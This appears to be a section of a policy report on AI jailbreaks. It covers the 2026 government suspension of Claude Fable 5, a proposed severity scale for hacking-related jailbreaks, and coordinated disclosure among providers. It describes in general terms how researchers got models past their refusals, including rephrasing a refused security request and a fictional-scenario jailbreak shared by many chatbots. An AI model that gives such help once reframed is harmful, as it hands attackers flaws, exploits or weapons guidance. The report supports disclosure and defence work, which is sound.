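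The estimate would be wrong if the two groups differed in other ways. A provider is likely to close the most dangerous accounts first, and their owners may also be the most determined to continue. Leaving dangerous accounts open for a study would be hard to justify, so researchers would have to use delays that occur anyway, for example while investigators are still tracing the rest of a network.

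Recognising the same person at different providers is harder. Companies could compare payment cards, phone numbers, devices and internet addresses. This would work well for tracking careless amateurs but badly for professionals, the misusers who matter most, because they use stolen cards, false names and other people's API keys. The study would also require competitors to exchange personal data about their users, including some who are innocent.

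Researchers could use total traffic to detect movement between providers without matching individuals. Suppose one provider tightens its safeguards against hacking but leaves those against fraud alone. If attempts at hacking then rise by 12% at a rival while attempts at fraud rise by 2%, some of the hackers have probably moved. This method needs only daily counts from the rival, provided it classifies requests in the same way throughout. However, companies release models and adjust filters so often that it would be hard to find several weeks in which only one thing changed. It would also be hard to detect a small number of very dangerous people in the totals.

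Services that pass customers' requests on to many different models may have the best data on switching between providers. Their records can show a customer getting a refusal from one model and sending the same question to another company's model a minute later. These customers might not be typical, since people who sign up for many models at once are unusually ready to switch. The records would also miss anyone who turned to a model on their own computer, so a study based on them would wrongly count some people as having given up.

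## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the grading of jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market because of a jailbreak, three days after the model's release. Rival models that could do the same work stayed available. Anthropic and other companies then began to draw up a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### From release to return

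Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should then reach only harmless material.

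Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. Researchers at several other companies had done so too, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both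 models from everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government said little in public about its reasons. CNAS reports that it acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model down, and that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a straightforward concern that if a jailbreak can turn a leading model into a hacking tool, the wrong people may get hold of it.

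Anthropic called the finding narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every provider would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*. Testing of another provider's model supports that argument. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, CNAS notes, and the June order didn't cover GPT-5.5. But the institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to long tasks that the model carries out by itself. So Amazon's finding wasn't the only warning about Fable, although Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

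Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after this change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, which would include the safeguards in place when the government issued its order. Resilient Cyber also reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but that claim isn't in Anthropic's announcement.

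The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government's worries about strong new models therefore went beyond Anthropic.

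### The objection that this was ordinary defensive work

Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. She says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the order, according to the technology news site Techzine. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes her account of the test, in which researchers gave Fable, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers asked for that instead. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

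Moussouris argues that defenders find flaws, fix them, and check that the fixes work every day, and that a company can't take that ability away from a model without making it worse at repairing code. She and more than a hundred other security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

Moussouris describes a script for testing repairs, and Anthropic apparently describes the same script as code that demonstrates an exploit. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one way to test a repair is to attack the repaired program and see whether the attack fails. The same script will succeed against an unrepaired copy, and a classifier can't distinguish the two uses by reading the script.

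Techzine reports that Moussouris denies any jailbreak took place. One did by the usual definition, since Fable refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers asked for it differently. But that definition doesn't require the result to be dangerous, and Anthropic largely agrees with her about the danger. It describes the behaviour as a borderline case inside the safety margin, which its classifiers blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block it, and routine coding was then interrupted more often, which is the kind of problem Moussouris had warned about.

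### What closing one provider achieves

Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, the order took nothing from an attacker who wanted this particular help, because the value of the model's help (V in the formula for an attacker's choice) was close to zero. Defenders lost more, because they would have used Fable for many other tasks. According to Techzine, Moussouris warned that the controls didn't cover open-weight or Chinese models, so attackers could use those instead.

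The comparison has limits, though. Anthropic ran it on its own product while trying to get that product back on sale, and doesn't say whether the other models needed a jailbreak too. Fable's results were also easy to match if, as Moussouris says, much of the code had publicly known flaws, which older models may have seen in training. The comparison doesn't show that other models could match what the technique would get from Fable on harder code. The case depends on Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and an outsider would need the full report and harder tests to check it.

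Withdrawing a single provider's model helps defenders when that model is well ahead of the others. Suppose a jailbroken model can find 50 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the best model still available can find 45 of them. Withdrawing the first model keeps five flaws from attackers. If the best alternative can find only ten, withdrawal keeps 40 from them, at least until a rival releases a model as good as the one withdrawn. If that takes four months, defenders have that long to repair the 40 flaws.

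Defenders can use the delay only if they know where the flaws are. The June order also covered Mythos 5, the version trusted organisations were using to look for flaws, so for two weeks it held up the people who could have used the delay. If the jailbreak was the problem, an order limited to Fable would have made more sense, because Mythos users already had a version with fewer safeguards and gained nothing from getting past Fable's.

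Withdrawing a model also has to protect the public better than a patch would. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in just over two weeks, and a withdrawal that ends when the patch arrives protects the public only until then. Withdrawal is most useful against a broad jailbreak that gives attackers something new and that the provider can't fix soon. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, met none of these conditions.

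When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the same results in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus refuses, the user may still get the flaws and the demonstration. This is reasonable only if the patch is meant to withhold what Fable alone can do. Anthropic's fuller description of the safeguards, published when Fable returned, confirms that aim. Fable's classifiers are meant to block "high-uplift" searches, which look for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic counts searches for flaws that other models can find as low-risk and expects to allow many of them.

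Anthropic's line between permitted and forbidden help therefore moves whenever a rival releases a better model. The line is also hard to apply, because a classifier has to allow or block a request before anyone knows which flaws are in the code or which models could find them. The safety margin makes up for some of that uncertainty by blocking more than necessary.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

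During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared scale for how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

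| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Output at expert level, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization: the effort needed to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
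| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise a jailbreak supplies, and ease of weaponization on how little skill with language models it takes to use. A jailbreak that takes great skill to operate but produces expert work scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert can pick out the good parts, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

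The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Under the draft, they may raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in common software, or if the jailbreak makes the total risk worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from reducing its own grade once it has the scores, but the company can still score the jailbreak low in the first place, and the capability gain score leaves the most room for that.

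For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that let attackers take over servers running a widely used piece of logging software. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. Both count as severe. In a third example, the jailbroken model produces the same output today, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the grade are both zero.

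### How a rival's safeguards change the grade

Other companies' models are among those tools, so the severity of a jailbreak at one provider depends on what the others allow. Suppose three providers sell equally capable models, and one jailbreak works on all of them. A jailbroken model's help to an attacker rates 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the best tool that needs no jailbreak rates 20. The capability gain from the jailbreak at the first provider then depends on whether the other two patch it.

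| Rivals that have blocked the jailbreak | Best help available elsewhere | Capability gain at the first provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 0 |
| One | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 60 |

Grading jailbreaks one provider at a time can make a weakness that the whole industry shares look harmless. Before anyone patches, each of the three companies can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers can get the same help from another company. All three jailbreaks are therefore graded CJS-0, and no company has a reason to hurry. Yet if all three patched, attackers would be left with help worth 20.

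The grade does put pressure on the last company that hasn't patched. Once both rivals have blocked the jailbreak, the third company's grade jumps, even though its own model hasn't changed. That company is in a similar position to the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's theory, which have little reason to be the first to screen bags but good reason to do it once the others do.

The relative measure still makes sense for a company deciding what to fix next, because it can patch only its own model, and a patch prevents little harm if attackers have an equally good alternative. But the measure leaves out the benefit of providers patching together. Assessors could capture that benefit by grading each jailbreak twice, once against rivals' models as they are and once against the tools that would remain if every provider blocked it. In the example, the first grade would be based on a gain of zero and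 the second on a gain of 60. The floor rule would already let assessors raise a grade for this reason, but the draft doesn't list it as one.

The draft also doesn't settle whether a rival's model counts as available if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks costs a few hundred dollars on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An assessor who counts everything attackers can get at that price will find small gains for almost all but the most capable models, but much larger gains if they count only what rivals' models do without a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum had faced the same difficulty when its members set danger thresholds for their models. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that common practices across the industry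 might help.

### Other proposals, and who does the grading

At least one scoring system treats shared weaknesses in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives a higher score to a jailbreak with a larger "blast radius", meaning that it affects more models and vendors. Under the CJS scale, a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models may have a capability gain of zero at all ten. CJS's breadth axis counts hacking tasks, not providers. 0DIN's count helps to show which jailbreaks the industry should hear about, while capability gain helps one company to order its own repairs.

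In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak grading system for the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond to three of the four axes in Anthropic's July draft. The article's short list omits discoverability, the fourth axis, and the number of providers affected, but the Forum may still consider either. If the Forum measures capability gain as Anthropic does and doesn't separately count providers, its grades will have the same blind spot for shared jailbreaks.

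Software security has long used such scores, with mixed results. CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be in theory, but Resilient Cyber points out that it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system matters. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. A jailbreak grade could mislead in the same way, because a technique does far more damage against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

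Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale that grades their products, and would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit, take over the work. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, but the concern is fair. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies already dispute the severity of what researchers report to them. Under CJS, a company lowers its own grade by finding that a rival's model can do the same thing, which gives it a strong incentive to look for such a model.

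CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry before judging the jailbreak's severity. Its four criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and independent tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain it. These criteria don't count how many providers are affected either, and they give little weight to help that is already available. But the testing would show which companies share a weakness. In June, officials would have learned within days whether Fable was the only model that could do what Amazon had reported.

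## Disclosing a flaw that several providers share

A researcher outside the AI companies may find a jailbreak that works on several of their models. If only one company hears about it, the others stay vulnerable, and attackers blocked by the patch can switch to those companies' models. The software industry has a similar problem, because different companies often build the same faulty component into their products. It usually responds with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the affected companies get time to fix it, and everyone then publishes together.

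### How coordination works in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. A case begins when a researcher who wants help sends a private report. According to CERT/CC's guide, its staff check the report and may decline it, for example because the flaw is minor. If they accept it, they contact the company responsible and set an embargo, a period in which the flaw stays secret. The embargo typically ends 45 days after they first try to contact the company.

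During the embargo, CERT/CC and the company work on a patch and warn other companies whose products contain the faulty component. If possible, they also give those companies the patch before the flaw is public. The company and the researcher see a draft of the public notice one or two weeks before it comes out. They all publish on the agreed date, so users learn about the flaw when they can install the patch.

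CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, even if there is no patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter limit wouldn't help. In CERT/CC's experience, keeping flaws secret until a company chooses to fix them doesn't work, because frustrated researchers publish them to force the company to act. CERT/CC allows more time if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and less if attackers are already using the flaw.

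Companies also patch flaws at different speeds. If the fastest one announces its patch immediately, attackers learn about a flaw that the others haven't fixed. When one company insists on publishing early, the coordinator can shorten the embargo for everyone or tell that company about the flaw later than the rest, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Telling more companies about a flaw protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each company has a 98% chance of keeping the flaw secret, the chance that all of them do is 90% with five companies and 36% with fifty. CERT/CC therefore recommends shorter embargoes for cases that involve many companies. Only a few companies sell leading AI models, so an embargo among them should be easier to keep than one that covers every computer maker.

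### Who heard about Meltdown and Spectre, and when

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in computer processors that let a program read memory it shouldn't have access to, including passwords and encryption keys. They come from features that make processors faster. The risk was greatest in cloud computing, where many customers run programs on the same machine. Fully fixing most of the flaws required redesigned processors, but software updates could block some of the attacks.

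Google's security researchers, who found the flaws, normally give companies 90 days before publishing. They extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, because several companies had to develop fixes together, as Intel (2018) explained in a letter to Congress. News of the flaws spread slowly.

| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | The processor companies Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Within ten days | Some of Arm's customers |
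| Around late October | Leading developers of the Linux operating system |
| Around Christmas | Developers of the BSD family of operating systems |
| January 2–3, 2018 | The public, CERT/CC, the US government and smaller cloud companies |

The secret began to leak well before January. Linux developers prepared the Meltdown fix in public but gave a different reason for it. Outsiders saw Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, accepting changes that slowed the system down, which he normally resists, and worked out that something serious was wrong. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports this from a panel of developers held three weeks after the news broke. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on January 2, according to Communications of the ACM, and Google released the details the next day, six days earlier than planned.

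The embargo had still held for about six months. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel, pointed out that if the news had come out in July, users would have waited months for any fix. The panel complained mainly about who had been told. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had months to prepare their cloud services, while smaller competitors had nothing ready. DatacenterDynamics reported at the time that several of these competitors, including OVH, Scaleway and DigitalOcean, set up a chat channel to share what they knew. Another small company switched its customers' websites to read-only mode while it waited for fixes.

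US senators were angry too. Senator Bill Nelson complained that customers, some of them Chinese, had known about the flaws months before the government did, Bay News 9 (2018) reported. An Arm executive blamed the delay on the flaws' unprecedented complexity and expected governments to hear sooner in future, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Intel said it had told only companies that could help with the repair, and argued that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any faster.

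Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, gave the Senate CERT/CC's view of the disclosure process. He called it "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had worried too much about leaks. He knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He also accepted that telling governments is awkward for companies that sell worldwide, because they must choose which governments to trust.

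Intel's argument also leaves out the quality of the repairs. One early update for Windows 7 let any user read protected memory and take full control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting. Developers had to write the Spectre fixes in secret, and some of these did not fix what they were supposed to. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning about a flaw, but it also leaves fewer people to check the repair.

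Manion calls a case horizontal if many companies must each make their own repair, and vertical if one company makes the repair and others pass it on. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is mainly a horizontal case, since OpenAI can't patch Gemini. It is also partly vertical, because many smaller companies build products on these models.

A disclosure system run by the largest AI providers could leave out smaller ones, as happened to small cloud companies. If the smaller providers have the weakest safeguards, misusers would go to them, and the large providers' patches would achieve much less. But smaller providers may be worse at keeping a secret. A coordinator could tell them a little later than the others, as CERT/CC does with companies that want to publish early, as long as they still have time to build a defence.

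### When a deadline helps

A publication deadline helps if it makes companies patch sooner, but it does harm if new attackers learn of the flaw before the slowest company has patched it. Suppose 20 attackers already know about a flaw, another 500 would start using it after publication, and the slowest company would take 120 days to patch without a deadline. One measure of that company's exposure is the number of attackers who know the flaw multiplied by the number of days they can use it.

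| What happens | Exposure in attacker-days |
|---|---|
| No publication, patch on day 120 | 20 × 120 = 2,400 |
| Publication on day 45, patch the same day | 20 × 45 = 900 |
| Publication on day 45, patch on day 60 | 900 + 520 × 15 = 8,700 |

In this example, the deadline cuts exposure by more than half if the company meets it, but more than triples exposure if the company is 15 days late. A delay of less than three days is enough for publication to do more harm than good. The result depends on how much the deadline speeds up the patch and how many new attackers publication attracts. CERT/CC justifies its 45-day deadline from experience and gives no figures for either effect.

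Publishing a flaw helps some attackers. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an attack from a public report or from the patch itself. It also says the security community has long held that responsible publication helps defenders more than attackers.

That view may apply less well to jailbreaks. Users of ordinary software often have to install a patch themselves, so they need to know it exists. The provider of a hosted AI model can patch it for every user at once, so publishing the details of a jailbreak protects fewer people directly. Publication can still put pressure on a slow provider, warn companies that nobody thought to tell, and help researchers develop better defences.

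### CERT/CC's notices about jailbreaks

CERT/CC has already used its software process for jailbreaks. It told OpenAI about a ChatGPT jailbreak on December 16, 2024, and published a notice 45 days later. OpenAI had dealt with the problem by then, according to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025).

In a second case that spring, two people each reported a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on several companies' chatbots. The first, which used a fictional scenario, worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) gives the dates when CERT/CC told each company.

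| Company | Told on | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 |
| X (for Grok) | April 8 | 17 |

The company behind Grok had about a third as much time to respond as most of its rivals. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, isn't on the list of companies that were told, although it may have heard another way.

The notice says that various companies sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek. The entries for the other six companies say that CERT/CC received none. DeepSeek described the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the notice lists it among the services on which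 that jailbreak works.

The case shows that a coordinator can get a warning to competing AI companies, including a Chinese one. But the notice doesn't show which of them fixed the problem, or when. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks on their own as low in severity, so the companies may have had little reason to hurry or to explain what they did. The case is a poor guide to how they would handle a jailbreak that gave useful help with a biological weapon.

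### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Most large providers accept outside reports of ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, but far fewer accept reports of jailbreaks. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, described the options in August 2026.

| Provider | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
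| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Unpaid programme open to anyone | No confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, for the same weapons | Paid bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a form for illegal content | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None through its flaw-reporting programme | – |

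Google's feedback buttons let a user mark an answer as unsafe, but not explain the technique that produced it. That makes them almost useless for reporting a universal jailbreak, because Google needs to know the technique to block it on other requests.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. The company may have acted on the report without writing back, but Barton-Cooper couldn't tell. One case can't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general.

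When a software company doesn't respond, CERT/CC's guidance allows the researcher to publish, preferably after giving the company a few days' warning. Publishing a working chemical weapons jailbreak would be reckless, so the researcher has much less power over an AI company that stays silent. Barton-Cooper used a weaker form of pressure by naming the company publicly while keeping the method secret.

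Staying silent may also help a company legally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks could help someone sue it for negligence. A company that acknowledges a report and then doesn't fix the flaw is in a worse position than one that can say it never knew. Courts could reverse this incentive by treating the lack of a working reporting channel as negligent in itself.

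Researchers face legal risks too. Testing whether a model gives harmful answers usually breaks the provider's terms of use, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws often don't cover jailbreaks.

### Telling a second provider

The two paid weapons programmes have strict confidentiality terms. Under OpenAI's terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" are confidential. Anthropic bars participants from revealing a jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, even after the company has fixed it.

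A researcher might find that one biological weapons jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, report it through Anthropic's programme and be paid. After Anthropic patches Claude, she may want to warn OpenAI, but the programme's agreement doesn't clearly allow it, and she could be sued if she misreads it. She would face the same uncertainty about telling Anthropic if she had reported the jailbreak to OpenAI first. She can ask for permission, but neither company has to give it or pass on the warning itself.

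In *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems for AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. They suggest competition is one reason. While a rival's model stays vulnerable, a company can advertise its own as safer, and some of its troublesome users may move to the rival.

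Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A jailbreak that leaks before the patch is ready could help someone build a weapon, and the dangerous answers a researcher collects remain dangerous after the patch. But these reasons don't justify hiding the technique from a rival's safety team or never disclosing that it existed. An embargo with an end date and an exception for other affected companies would deal with both risks.

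Anthropic's Fable 5 jailbreak programme comes close to this. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme soon after the US government forced Fable 5 off the market. The programme shows that a leading provider can accept such terms. But it pays nothing, so researchers who want money still have a reason to choose a closed programme or a black market.

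Strict terms can also put skilled people off. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent even if the company rejected their report. These comments don't show how many researchers stayed away. But a researcher who stays away has no safe way left to report a jailbreak and may publish it on social media, where attackers can use it against every provider.

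### One report for many companies

Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI called for a standard format for flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share reports. This led to a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on flaw disclosure by third parties, and then to a working tool, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Myers reported for Stanford University's AI institute that, after the 2025 proposal, its developers were also discussing a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center" with possible partners.

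The tool, FLARE-AI, is an open-source website for reporting flaws in any AI system. Longpre and colleagues first examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms they studied had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories. A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in all their forms. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports.

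FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It sends people with such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For everything else, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required and up to 24 more are optional. The software then produces a standard report that other computer systems can read and suggests companies, databases and coordinators that should receive it, though the reporter decides where to send it.

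One possible recipient of a report is CERT/CC. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have tried it on only one model and not know that others share the weakness. CERT/CC's staff can check whether other models are affected and contact the companies that make them, even if the report names only one company.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the system was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested early versions on real flaws, which helped improve the form, but nobody had measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster patches. It also can't make a company read the reports it receives, and it doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement they have already signed.

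Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would then have a limited embargo to fix the problem. Afterwards the finder could describe the work publicly and would receive a bounty paid by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were, and how long each company took to fix them.

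The clearinghouse would test the technique of the researcher who found a jailbreak for Claude and ChatGPT on Gemini, Grok and other models. It would tell every affected company on the same day, and she wouldn't need to work out what one company's contract allowed her to tell another. Software researchers can press a company to fix a flaw by threatening to publish it. The clearinghouse's published statistics would replace some of that pressure, because they would show that a company that ignored the report had an unfixed jailbreak.

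The clearinghouse will take time to set up, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to change their own programmes first by accepting reports all year, publishing their grading standard, and rewriting their confidentiality agreements. The new agreements would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers tell governments and other affected companies about a flaw. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

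Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every software flaw that affects several companies. He listed alternatives without choosing one, including a more formal network of coordinators, a group of national response teams, and non-profits or businesses independent of any one government. He also warned that government involvement might make companies less willing to take part. The number of companies is less of a problem in AI, but trust between countries may be a bigger one. A US clearinghouse with close links to the government might have trouble getting Chinese companies to cooperate, and those companies might worry about what it did with reports on their models. DeepSeek did answer CERT/CC, which is mildly encouraging.

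Other groups are working on similar channels. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation proposed a confidential exchange that would analyse AI security incidents and near misses and warn those affected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. If several such bodies appear and don't share reports with each other, researchers will again have to work out whom to tell.

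### Are jailbreaks too hard to fix for this to work?

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a provider can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports their claim for variants of known strategies, but Anthropic expects deeper weaknesses to take weeks or months to fix.

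Google is therefore probably right about some jailbreaks, but a slow repair justifies a longer embargo, not refusing reports. Fully fixing Meltdown and Spectre required new processors, yet the companies still used the six-month embargo to prepare partial fixes. An AI provider that can't yet fix the underlying problem can search its records for people using the technique and close their accounts, or temporarily tighten a filter.

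The number of reports may be a bigger practical problem. Finding a flaw in a processor takes rare skill, but many people can get a chatbot to say something it shouldn't. Trivial or duplicate reports could fill an open channel and hide the few that matter. CERT/CC deals with this by turning down minor cases, and AI companies could do the same once they agree on how to grade severity.

### Warning companies without teaching attackers

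Any system that collects unpatched jailbreaks is an attractive target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports by default; the reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves. A clearinghouse that tests and grades jailbreaks would have to store them. One break-in could expose techniques that work on many companies' models, so the clearinghouse would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

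Each company that receives a jailbreak could also leak or misuse it. A provider might try it on a rival's model to make the rival look bad, or an employee might sell it. This risk grows with every recipient, but a company can't build a good defence from a vague warning. The clearinghouse could test the models itself, send full details only to companies whose models fail, and tell the others nothing until the embargo ends.

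Deciding what to tell the public afterwards is harder. Timm and colleagues found that known techniques kept working in newly written prompts, so withholding a jailbreak's exact wording may not protect a provider that hasn't patched. An experienced attacker might be able to rebuild the jailbreak from a general description of its mechanism, but outside researchers need that same description to study the weakness and test new defences.

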